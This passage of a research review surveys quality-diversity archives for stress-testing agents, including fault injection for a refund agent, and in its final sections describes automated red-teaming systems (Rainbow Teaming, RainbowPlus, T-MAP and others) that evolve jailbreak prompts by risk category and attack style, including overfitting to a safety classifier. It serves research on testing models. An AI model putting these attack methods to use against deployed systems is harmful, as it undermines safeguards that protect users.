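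The score also depends on what the judge counts as failure. In 13.4% of the flips, the agent took the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. The judge made mistakes too, accepting totals of 10,102 and 8,862 on a task where the correct answer was 21,042. For the refund agent, checking the shop's database would be more reliable, but it wouldn't catch an agent that paid the right amount and told the customer something else.

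Training with this system raised the web agent's completion rate from 48.1% to 57.5% against three adversaries from the training process. Against Kimi-K3, a stronger model not used in training, the rate rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. These results come from the simulated pages, and the researchers did not test the success-flip reward separately from the rest of the method, so its contribution is unknown.

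A success flip doesn't show that the task was still possible. Disabling all three of the shop's tools would turn every clean success into a failure and score 100%. In the archive, this fault would occupy the cell for explicit, permanent faults and never be replaced, since no other fault could score higher. Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether tasks were still possible after an injection, and their world model sometimes removed controls that a task needed.

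One possible check is to write a script with knowledge of the fault and see whether it can still complete the task. The script must use only information available to the agent. In the refund example, it could get the correct total of $64.00 from the search results. If the agent could see only the wrong total, the fault would be unfair, even though a script given the right answer could issue the correct refund. A check that takes less work is to require the agent to succeed at least once under the fault, but this would also reject fair faults that are very hard.

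A reasonable fitness for testing is therefore the share of clean successes that the fault turns into failures, minus the share that fail when replayed without the fault. Both shares exclude impossible tasks. An archive meant for training may need a different score, such as learnability, which favours items the agent solves only sometimes.

### Lucky elites

Agent rollouts are slow and expensive, so a real archive may give each new fault fewer than 20. Suppose it gives each one four, and ignore the clean comparison for simplicity. A fault with a true failure rate of 50% will score four out of four one time in 16. Among 50 such faults, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

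1 − (15/16)⁵⁰ ≈ 96%.

MAP-Elites makes this mistake permanent. The lucky fault enters its cell with a score of 100%, and a new fault can replace it only by scoring higher, which is impossible. A fault with a true failure rate of 90% would also score four out of four about two times in three, but the archive would reject it because it only ties the existing score.

*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for scores with no upper limit. Only an item with a luckier score can replace an elite that has a lucky score, so the stored scores become steadily less realistic.

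Noise can also put an item in the wrong cell. If a sensor wrongly shows a four-legged robot walking on three legs, the robot may take over the three-legged cell, because no robot that really walks on three legs can match its speed. The refund archive avoids this by taking each descriptor from the fault's written description. An axis that recorded whether the agent retried would be noisy, since the agent might retry in one rollout and give up in the next.

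The simplest remedy is to test every candidate more times and average the results. With 20 rollouts, a fault that causes failure half the time will almost never do so in all 20, but it has about a 0.6% chance of doing so in at least 16. Among 50 such faults, there is a one-in-four chance that at least one appears to have a failure rate of 80% or more. The extra tests also leave fewer evaluations for new candidates. In the robot experiments of Flageat, Huber and colleagues, a budget of 1,024 evaluations per round allowed either 1,024 new candidates with one test each or 32 with 32 tests each.

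Other methods concentrate the tests on promising items. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes one in which a newcomer can replace an elite only after it has had as many tests as the elite. Weak newcomers drop out early, and each challenge triggers another test of the elite. This saves evaluations, but it is slow because each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

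Extract-ME, introduced by Flageat and colleagues, uses a fixed 25% of each round's evaluations to retest stored items. With 128 evaluations per round, 96 go to new candidates and 32 to retests. The algorithm removes the chosen items from the archive, adds the new results to their earlier ones, and reinserts the items under the usual rule. Each cell holds up to eight items, so a runner-up can take over when an elite that scored well by luck loses its place. On simulated robot tasks, Extract-ME did at least as well as the best existing method on each task and better than all of them on one.

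A simpler method that retests the whole archive every round also did well, but two of the robot tasks had archives too large for the evaluation budget. A fault archive may be small enough for this method, since six cells with two faults each would need only 12 retests per round.

Keeping several items per cell also reduces the collapse inside cells. The explicit, one-off cell could hold both the permission error and the timeout it replaced, but its eight places could also all go to reworded timeouts. Röpke and colleagues filter out rewritten problems whose wording is too close to the original. This filter would stop trivial copies but let through a thoroughly reworded timeout. They also replace a small share of their archive with clean seed problems at regular intervals, so that errors introduced by mutation don't build up.

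Deep-Grid, an older method, keeps many items in each cell and chooses parents within the cell in proportion to their fitness. Any newcomer can replace a stored item, even one with a higher score, so an item that scored well by luck can't stay for long. Flageat and Cully point out that this also makes it hard to keep the best items.

Whichever method is used, the scores that elites were selected on are likely to be too high. Researchers therefore test the elites again and use the new results to place them in a corrected archive. Flageat, Huber and colleagues use the median of 512 re-evaluations when they can't measure the true values directly. This takes little computation in a fast simulator, but a lot for an agent that makes dozens of model calls per task. For the refund archive, 100 fresh rollouts per elite would measure each failure rate to within about ten percentage points.

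### Voronoi cells

The number of cells in a grid is the product of the number of divisions on each axis. Adding axes for three tools, four failure modes, three task stages and five error sizes to the six-cell archive would give 6 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,080 cells. Each cell would get few tests, and as the archive filled up, each elite would be less likely to become a parent.

*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) describes a version of MAP-Elites in which the user fixes the number of cells in advance, regardless of the number of axes. The algorithm scatters many random points over the feature space, then clusters them to find that number of well-spread centres. Each item belongs to the cell of its nearest centre, and the rest of MAP-Elites stays the same.

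Finding the nearest centre takes more computation than looking up a grid cell, but the difference is trivial compared with the computation needed to run an agent. Measuring the distance between descriptors is a harder problem. The measure is obvious for positions in a maze, but for faults the user would have to decide whether changing a timeout into a wrong total is a bigger step than moving the timeout to another tool. The cells are also harder to interpret, because one cell may mix several tools and types of fault.

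### Directed mutation

In standard MAP-Elites, each mutation is random and uses nothing learned from earlier ones. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) introduces CMA-ME, which keeps the grid but changes how the search generates new items. It uses several small searches, called emitters, each of which draws candidates from its own normal distribution.

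One kind of emitter shifts its distribution towards the candidates that improved the archive, ranking those that filled empty cells above those that beat an existing elite. If none of its candidates improved the archive, it restarts from a randomly chosen elite.

Fontaine and colleagues compared CMA-ME with MAP-Elites on strategies for the card game Hearthstone, using a 100 × 100 grid. CMA-ME filled 28.9% of the cells, while MAP-Elites filled 21.2%. CMA-ME also more than doubled the QD-score, which is the sum of the fitness of all elites. Its best strategy won 64.1% of games, compared with 48.6% for the best MAP-Elites strategy.

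The method needs items made of continuous numbers, such as the 104 network weights that defined each Hearthstone strategy. It could tune the length of a delay or the size of an error in an order total, but it has no natural way to move from a timeout to a permission error. It also benefits from many tests. Each Hearthstone trial evaluated 50,000 strategies, with 200 games per strategy.

A related method needs even more evaluations per new item. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) used 16,384 evaluations to produce 32 candidates for the archive. Few testers could run that many agent rollouts.

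### Archives without a grid

A novelty archive uses distances between items instead of fixed cells. According to *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017), the original version adds an item if its average distance from its nearest neighbours exceeds a threshold. Later versions also let a better item replace a similar one. The archive can grow into regions that nobody defined in advance, but the user has to choose a distance measure and a threshold.

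If strong items are easier to find near the middle of the feature space, they gradually replace weaker but more unusual items near the border of such an archive. In a fault archive, this would be a slow form of collapse, as stronger and more ordinary faults replace rare ones. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes a rule that guards against this by comparing novelty as well as fitness before one item can replace another.

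### Learned descriptors

The user can also let a neural network choose the features. AURORA, presented in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), uses a network to compress the raw data from each evaluation into a short list of numbers, which serves as the descriptor. As the archive grows, the network trains on the new data and the descriptors change. The algorithm then has to empty the archive, recompute every descriptor and reinsert the items with new distance thresholds, as *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) explains.

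Learned descriptors need not make the search much worse. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that they performed only very slightly worse than hand-chosen features in robot tasks. For a tool-using agent, descriptors could be learned from the log of each rollout, which might reveal differences that a fault's written description leaves out.

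A network that learns the archive's axes by compressing logs may pick up features that have little to do with how a fault works. Text embeddings of attack prompts varied more with the harmful request than with the attack strategy, and a network trained on refund logs could likewise separate kettles from toasters before it separated timeouts from wrong totals. The axes would have no names, so the user could easily miss this. They would also change with each retraining, so comparing the archive's coverage from month to month would mean little.

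## Archives of training environments

Nobody appears to have published a MAP-Elites archive of faults for tool-using agents. The closest work builds archives of environments, such as football positions, mazes and maths problems, either to test an agent or to train one. An environment is much like a fault, because it sets the conditions the agent has to cope with and can be too easy, usefully hard or impossible.

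Generating environments automatically is an older idea. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved obstacle courses and paired each one with a simulated two-legged walker that was learning to cross it. POET looked for courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and regularly tried walkers on each other's courses. Walkers trained from scratch on the most challenging courses failed, while walkers that had first learned on other courses succeeded. A successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aimed to keep inventing new challenges for longer.

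### Regret

POET trains a specialist for each course. Later systems trained one general agent and needed a score for choosing its levels, a level being one particular environment, such as a single maze. The agent's failure rate is a poor score. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, point out that it often leads to levels that no agent could solve. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible one:

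regret = best achievable score − agent's score.

If the refund agent succeeds in 30% of rollouts under some fault and a perfect agent would succeed in 90%, the regret is 0.6. If the fault disables all three of the shop's tools, both agents would fail every time, so the regret is 0 and the fault gets no credit, though it would if faults were scored by success flips.

Perfect agents are seldom available, so *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses weaker agents as stand-ins. Its system, MADRID, searches for situations in which TiZero, a program that plays a football video game, makes mistakes. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the strongest such program at the time. The stand-ins, called reference policies, are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game.

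Each stored item is a starting position, made up of coordinates for the ball and 20 outfield players. Two axes divide the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and a third records the reference policy, which gives 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells. Mutation shifts the ball and players by small random amounts, with CMA-ME directing the search. From each position, the reference policy plays a short game against TiZero, and TiZero plays one against a copy of itself. The fitness is

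estimated regret = reference policy's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself,

where a goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. The game stops at the first goal, and MADRID averages over four repeats. If the reference policy scores in three games and the fourth has no goal, its result is 0.75. If TiZero scores once against itself, concedes once and has two games without a goal, its result is 0. The estimated regret is then 0.75, out of a possible 2.

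With random positions and no archive, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is better than the reference policies. A second baseline kept the archive but filled it with new random positions instead of mutated elites. It matched MADRID early on and then fell behind, so the mutations helped as well as the selection. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored about 70% of the time, in games less than a twentieth of the normal length.

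One position reached a regret of 1.75, which would result if, for example, the reference policy scored in all four of its games and TiZero conceded in three of its four games against itself. With only four repeats, the most extreme scores are probably partly due to luck.

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring positions and found that TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and sprinted so constantly that it struggled to stop an opponent who walked. They had to identify these mistakes themselves because none of the grid's axes records the type of mistake. The grid guaranteed variety in where the ball was, but the same offside pass could fill many cells, including all 51 for one part of the pitch, one for each reference policy.

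### Predicting behaviour before running the agent

A MADRID run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, reduce the number of real runs with a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how the agent will behave in an environment. Their method, DSAGE, repeats four steps:

1. A quality-diversity search fills a temporary archive, using only predicted scores and features.
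2. The system picks one environment at random from each block of neighbouring cells and runs the real agent in it.
3. The results go into a permanent archive according to the true scores and features.
4. The surrogate trains on the new results.

Bhatt and colleagues tested DSAGE on mazes and on levels of a Super Mario game.

| | Maze | Mario level |
|---|---|---|
| Stored item | 16 × 16 grid of walls and spaces | 32 numbers that a generative network turns into a level |
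| Axes | Number of walls; length of the agent's path | Number of certain tiles in the upper half; number of jumps the agent makes |
| Fitness | 1 if the maze is solvable, otherwise 0 | Share of the level the agent completes |
| Mutation | Reset ten random squares | CMA-ME |
| Evaluations DSAGE needed | 33,930 | 2,464 |
| Evaluations needed without a surrogate | 100,000 | 5,760 |

The last two rows give the number of evaluations each method took to reach the same QD-score. With its full budget, DSAGE filled 40% of the maze grid and 30% of the Mario grid.

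Neither fitness function rewards the agent's failure. In the maze archive, difficulty varies along the path-length axis. At the top end of that axis, the agent never reached the goal. The archive therefore holds solvable mazes of every difficulty, including ones the agent fails to solve. A fault archive could work the same way, with fairness as the fitness and the agent's response as an axis.

The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate. For mazes, it first predicts how often the agent will visit each square, then uses this to predict the path length. In one check, only 0.06% of the mazes landed in the predicted cell, and the average miss was 54 cells on a 256 × 162 grid. The predictions were still good enough to spread the real runs over the grid, and the results of those runs then corrected the surrogate.

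Without the intermediate prediction and the sampling by blocks, however, the method needed 85,329 evaluations for the mazes, and on the Mario levels it did worse than CMA-ME with no surrogate. Much of the benefit of sampling by blocks came from retraining the surrogate more often, about 220 times during a maze experiment instead of six or seven.

Because of all that retraining, maze experiments with block sampling took about 30 hours, compared with four or five without it. The extra time is worthwhile only when running the agent is slow, as when each rollout takes dozens of calls to a large language model. For the refund agent, a surrogate could take a fault and a customer's request as input and predict whether the agent would pay the wrong amount, so that real rollouts are needed only for the faults that look most informative.

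### Learnability

TiZero didn't learn during the search, so MADRID could simply look for the highest regret. Training, by contrast, needs faults that the agent copes with only some of the time, and a common score for finding them is

learnability = p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate. The score is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement, so their product is the expected improvement.

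Failure rate, regret and learnability can rank the same faults quite differently. In this invented example, the order also lists item prices, so a wrong total is detectable. A stronger reference agent substitutes for the perfect agent.

| Fault | Agent succeeds | Reference succeeds | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout on one call | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
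| Total 40% too high | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Total 5% too high | 0% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All tools disabled | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The total that is 5% too high is the best fault to find for testing, because this agent never handles it and a better agent does. It is useless for training until the agent first succeeds on it, and the cruder error is more useful there.

Learnability also needs no reference agent. Many training methods instead estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. Rutherford and colleagues checked two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task and found that neither reliably identified the levels the robot solved only sometimes. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

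The researchers' own method is simple. By default, it tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable and mixes them with new random ones. It did better than the regret-based methods on four sets of tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted its learnability score. Others are still trying to improve regret estimates. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, especially in large environments, and proposed a better one.

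### Maths problems that evolve with the model

DéjàQ, the archive of maths problems built by Röpke and colleagues, uses learnability as its fitness. Each item is a problem with its answer, and the only axis is the problem's setting, such as professional, economic or recreational. The language model that trains on the problems also writes them, using three kinds of mutation:

- It moves the problem to a new setting without changing the numbers. A question about fog crossing a city becomes one about fog crossing an experimental field, and the answer stays the same.
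- It inserts a sentence that has no bearing on the answer.
- It changes the mathematics, for example by making the fog slow down as it advances, and works out a new answer.

To score a problem, the model attempts it K times, and if a share p̂ of the attempts are correct, the estimated learnability is

K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂).

The first factor corrects for small samples' tendency to understate the variation. Four correct answers out of eight give 8/7 × 0.25, or about 0.29. Stored scores decay over time, and the system updates them whenever a problem comes up in training, so a problem that the model has mastered gradually becomes easier to displace from its cell.

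Röpke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and compared it with two baselines. One drew random problems from the original templates. The other used the same archive and score but could only resample those templates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test set | Before training | Random templates | Archive, resampling only | DéjàQ, new settings only | DéjàQ, all mutations |
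|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the templates | 88.0 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| With one extra clause | 77.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| With two extra clauses | 62.6 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 (unlike the templates) | 68.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Novel problems written by GPT-5 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 89.0 |

Both baselines made the model worse. One of them had the archive and the learnability score, so those two parts were evidently not enough, and the improvement depended on the newly written problems. The experiment did not test new problems without the grid, so the grid's contribution is unknown. The gains are clearest on problems that resemble the templates. On the last two test sets, the improvement over the untrained model is within the margin of error.

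The researchers also measured conditional value at risk, the average success rate on the hardest fraction of the problems, such as the hardest tenth. DéjàQ matched or beat the baselines at every fraction they chose.

A stronger model judged 22% of the problems written by the untrained model invalid when only the setting could change, and 44% when all three mutations were allowed. At first, learnability filtered out some of the invalid problems, because a problem with a wrong answer key usually looks unsolvable. After training, problems with high learnability were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suspect that a stronger model has trouble writing problems that are both valid and still hard for it, so a larger share of the hard problems are faulty. Similarly, as the refund agent improves, a larger share of the faults in an archive that still defeat it might be unfair or wrongly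 marked by the success check.

### When the opponent changes

In DéjàQ, only the model's skill changes. If both sides of a contest evolve, a stored score can lose its meaning entirely, because it describes a result against an opponent that no longer exists. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, present a method, GAME for short, that evolves two opposing sides in turn. It keeps the scores comparable as follows:

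1. One side stays fixed for a whole generation and supplies a set of opponents.
2. The evolving side gets a separate archive for each opponent, so two items compete for a cell only if they faced the same one.
3. At the end of the generation, the algorithm pools the elites, groups them by behaviour and takes the best from each group. These become the opponents for the other side.
4. When a side's turn comes round again, it starts with empty archives. A selection of its earlier elites plays the new opponents, and their new results give the archives a start.

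In the largest experiment, each side had 100 opponents and 25 cells per opponent. Retesting every old elite against every new opponent would have taken 250,000 evaluations, two and a half times the budget for a generation. Retesting a selection of 100 elites took 10,000.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a related method for training agents in two-player games that keeps a separate store of high-regret environments for each opponent. The environment with the highest average regret may not be in the hardest pairing of environment and opponent.

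Anne and colleagues tried GAME on three games. In a battle game, each item is a behaviour tree, a set of rules that controls 160 soldiers. Mutation adds, deletes or replaces rules or copies some from another tree, and fitness is the damage done to the enemy. In a wrestling game, each item is the body of a soft robot built from a 5 × 5 grid of blocks. Mutation changes up to three blocks, and fitness is the share of time spent closest to the centre of the ring. In a version of the card game Hearthstone, each item is a deck of 30 cards. Mutation swaps cards, and fitness is the difference in the players' remaining life.

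The decks are placed on two hand-chosen axes, average card cost and how much the costs vary. For the other two games, an image model turns video frames of the contest into 2,560 numbers. A grid over so many dimensions is impossible, so the cells form during the search. A new behaviour gets its own cell if it is farther from every existing cell centre than the two closest centres are from each other. One of those two is then removed.

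The main comparison was with a search that evolved each side separately against fixed opponents. In wrestling, GAME filled slightly less of the behaviour space (38.8% versus 42.5%), but its best robots did much better in a tournament. In the card game, it produced significantly better decks in seven of ten comparisons but filled only about half as many cells. The fixed-opponent decks had adapted to the one deck they were evolved to beat. The equivalent in a fault archive would be a set of faults tuned to the quirks of one version of one agent.

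An arms race developed in one of three runs of the battle game. The share of one side's elites with a rule for attacking the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40%, while the share of the other side's elites with a rule for healing archers rose from 1% to 30%.

Anne and colleagues measure novelty with an idea from *Enhanced POET*, which counts an environment as new if the agents rank in a different order on it. The same idea could help check fault families. If five agents rank in the same order under two differently worded timeouts but in a different order under a wrong total, the two timeouts probably belong in the same family.

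### From levels to tool faults

Reference policies carry over well to fault sets. The refund agent could be compared with its own earlier versions, with agents built on other models, or with a script that knows about the fault. MADRID's results suggest that the references needn't be better than the agent overall, as long as each is better in some situations. Each reference has to run under every fault, which takes more computation. The references can also all miss the same fault. If every reference agent accepts a total that is 5% too high, the estimated regret is zero, even though the fault is fair and a more careful agent would have caught it.

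The maze and battle game experiments relied on simulations that take little compute, which a fault archive doesn't have. Each evaluation in the maze experiment averaged the results of 50 agent runs, so even DSAGE's reduced number of evaluations required about 1.7 million runs. The battle game used 100,000 evaluations in each of 20 generations. A fault archive with a budget of 20,000 rollouts could give 1,000 faults 20 rollouts each, so its grid would have to be small.

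Most of these systems also rely on levels made of numbers or simple symbols, which a program can change slightly at random. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) shows the advantage of this. It trains language models on problems from a generator with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice and faces per die. The method starts with settings spread over a grid, favours those that produce problems the model has solved at least once but not reliably, and changes one setting at a time. On the dice problems, the trained model reached 71.8% accuracy, against 33.3% for the best baseline. Without mutation, the method reached only 33.5%, even though it still tried random settings. It takes its scores from rollouts that training already needs, which would suit an agent that takes a lot of compute to run.

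Faro and colleagues note that their approach is limited to problems with such a generator. Faults only partly meet this requirement. Some features, such as the length of a delay, are adjustable settings, and the tool and the type of fault can be chosen from a menu, but this limits faults to the types already listed. A language model can write new types, as in DéjàQ, but the share of invalid problems in DéjàQ shows how much checking this would need.

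If the fault families are already known, balanced sampling is a simpler way to keep faults varied. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) collected 177,700 tool responses from agents running on nine public benchmarks and sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families. During training, it injects failures evenly across the families, so that the agent meets rare failures often enough to learn how to recover. This method needs no archive and no extra rollouts to score the faults. But it doesn't search for the hardest fault in each family, and families drawn from error messages will tend to leave out silent faults.

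## Archives of red-teaming prompts

Archives of red-teaming prompts use one language model to rewrite stored prompts and another to judge the results. MADRID makes new football positions by moving the players small random distances, but random changes to a prompt usually turn it into nonsense.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, introduced this approach, with MADRID as their model. They searched for prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers. Their grid has ten risk categories on one axis, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles on the other, such as role play or slang. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A round of the search works as follows:

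1. The system picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell for its offspring, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
2. A mutator model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style.
3. If the result is too close in wording to its parent, the system discards it.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

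Standard MAP-Elites makes an item first and then determines which cell it belongs to. Choosing the cell in advance keeps the mutator from missing whole categories and directs effort towards the cells that need it. In a fault archive, this would help if the mutator wrote mostly timeouts. Choosing in advance also removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts, but then nothing confirms that a prompt fits its cell. If the mutator is prompted for role play and produces slang, the archive still files the prompt under role play.

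After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against two small Llama models and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 had no part in the search. Each archive mainly shows the weaknesses of the model it was built on. About half of the prompts also worked on other models, but the rate varied widely. Prompts evolved against Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on that model and 1% of the time on Llama 2.

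### Testing the parts of Rainbow Teaming

The similarity filter in step 3 discards about 24% of rewritten prompts. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, the measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found prompts that worked in almost any cell and copied them from cell to cell. Even with the filter, two prompts with different parents can be nearly identical, because the filter compares each prompt only with its own parent.

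Samvelyan and colleagues also tried writing every prompt from scratch and, separately, mutating prompts only within their own cells, but both were less successful than the full method. In another experiment, the archive held trivia questions that a small model gets wrong, sorted by topic, question word and length. Writing these from scratch lowered coverage from 97% to 90% and raised self-BLEU from 0.50 to 0.60. Reusing stored items therefore made the questions more varied as well as more effective.

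The choice of judge mattered too. In one test, the researchers replaced the pairwise comparisons with a score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The archive scored higher on Llama Guard but lower on GPT-4, which suggests that the search had overfitted to the classifier. Many prompts also soon reached the maximum score, after which the archive hardly changed. Pairwise comparison has no maximum, so the judge can keep finding improvements.

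Four of the researchers checked the automatic evaluators on 100 answers. The researchers agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. The evaluators did less well on an archive of cybersecurity prompts, where an automatic test counted every prompt as a success against all four targets, while human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%.

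### Several prompts per cell

Rainbow Teaming can return at most 100 prompts from a 100-cell grid. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6, where the score is the probability a judge model gives to the label "unsafe". This lets the system score each candidate separately rather than compare it with every prompt in the cell.

With 1,000 rounds and 20 mutations per round, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts against one target, Ministral-8B, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Most of the difference comes from the storage rule. The diversity of the full set is unclear because Dang and colleagues measured diversity only on a reduced archive containing the top-scoring prompt from each cell. That archive was about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's.

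The paper's headline success rate, 95.55% compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, also comes from the reduced archive. The full archive reached 87.39% on the same test. Even that figure may be too high. The search used a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 and the final test used a larger one, so a search that exploited the smaller version's mistakes could score higher if the larger version makes the same mistakes.

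### Attackers trained for a cell

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, assign the attacker a cell and reward it for a successful attack of the right kind. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. The reward is the average, over the target's answers, of

probability of the assigned category × probability of the assigned style × harm score.

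Judge models supply an attack's harm score and the probabilities that it matches the requested category and style. If all three are 0.9, the reward is about 0.73, but if the style probability is only 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08. A fault adversary with this reward would gain almost nothing by injecting a timeout when asked for a wrong total, however often the agent failed.

The method trains four attackers, all based on the small model GPT-2, and divides the styles among them. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets those it already tends to produce. The attackers also learn from a shared store that keeps several prompts for each cell and replaces the least harmful prompt when a cell is full.

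These are the results against Llama-3.1-8B. GFlowNets is a method that trains a model to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, and REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80.2 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 102.2 |

Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.7 for all three trained methods. So on this target, the new method's prompts were no stronger on average, and it did better because it filled more cells.

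Rainbow Teaming's 40% coverage is striking because its own grid fills almost by design. Here, judge models assigned its prompts to cells. The grid and set-up also differed, but the low figure suggests that the judges put many prompts written for different cells into the same one.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was trained on labels from the same judges that later measured its coverage. Wang and colleagues therefore had a different model relabel the attack styles. The new method's QD-score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 and GFlowNets' fell from 80.2 to 71.7, so the new method still ranked higher. They kept the original harm scores, so this check could not detect errors in them.

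### Scoring what an agent did

All these archives are based on judging a model's text. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the method to tool-using agents and evaluates their actions. It still stores harmful user requests, and the tools work normally, so it isn't a fault archive, but it is a useful precedent because it had to compare whole agent runs on a small budget.

The grid has eight risk categories and eight attack styles. The researchers tested agents in five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each method could try 300 prompts per environment, or fewer than five per cell. A judge model read the record of each run and assigned one of four levels:

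- The agent refused and called no tools.
- It called tools, but the calls produced errors.
- It completed part of the harmful task.
- It completed the harmful task.

A prompt replaces the current elite in its cell if it reaches a higher level. When the levels are equal, the judge compares the two runs and picks the one that got closer to the goal. This comparison lets the archive keep improving even though the scale has only four steps. On 96 runs, the judge's levels correlated with those of human annotators at 0.83.

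T-MAP also uses the run records to guide mutation. It uses one model to identify why the parent prompt worked and why the prompt in the target cell fell short. A graph records how often each tool call succeeded or failed when it followed another. The standard evolution baseline rewrites prompts as Rainbow Teaming does, but without this information.

### Different cells, similar contents

The *T-MAP* researchers warn that a full archive isn't necessarily a varied one, because an attacker could apply eight styles to the same sequence of tool calls. They therefore measured diversity separately. Their figures, averaged over the five environments with GPT-5-mini as the agent, were:

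| Method | Cells with a completed attack | Distinct action sequences | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 1.9% | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Repeated fresh attempts | 10.0% | 6.0 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 9.2 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Standard evolution | 32.5% | 12.8 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

An action sequence is the ordered list of tools the agent called. The table counts only sequences that completed an attack, across every prompt tried. The two similarity measures cover the 64 prompts left in the archive at the end, and higher values mean the prompts are more alike.

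Standard evolution found far more ways to complete an attack than writing one prompt per cell, but its prompts were more alike in wording (self-BLEU of 0.45 against 0.33), probably because it copies from successful parents. The researchers conclude that the prompts converged in meaning too, but the embedding similarity was 0.52 with or without the search, so only the convergence in wording has clear support. Rainbow Teaming's trivia questions became less alike when the search reused earlier ones, so evolution doesn't inevitably make prompts more alike, although those runs had a similarity filter.

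The action counts show more overlap than the text measures do. Standard evolution ended with completed attacks in an average of about 21 of the 64 cells but found only 12.8 distinct successful sequences, so at least eight of those cells repeated a sequence from another cell. T-MAP had completed attacks in about 37 cells and found 21.8 distinct sequences, so at least 15 of its cells were repeats. It found more sequences than standard evolution mostly because it completed attacks in more cells.

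Attacks with the same sequence of tool calls can do different things, since an agent can use the same email tool to send many kinds of message. Adding one pointless call to an old attack also makes it count as a new sequence.

### A map with 625 cells

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the archive to map where a model is vulnerable. Its two continuous axes are how indirectly a prompt asks for something and how much authority the user claims. A language model rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on both, and the ratings place the prompt in a 25 × 25 grid. Two other models rate the answer for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating becomes the score. Each search ran for 15,000 rounds.

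| Target | Cells filled | Cells scoring above 0.5 | Average score | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 370 | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 146 | 0.73 | 165.8 |
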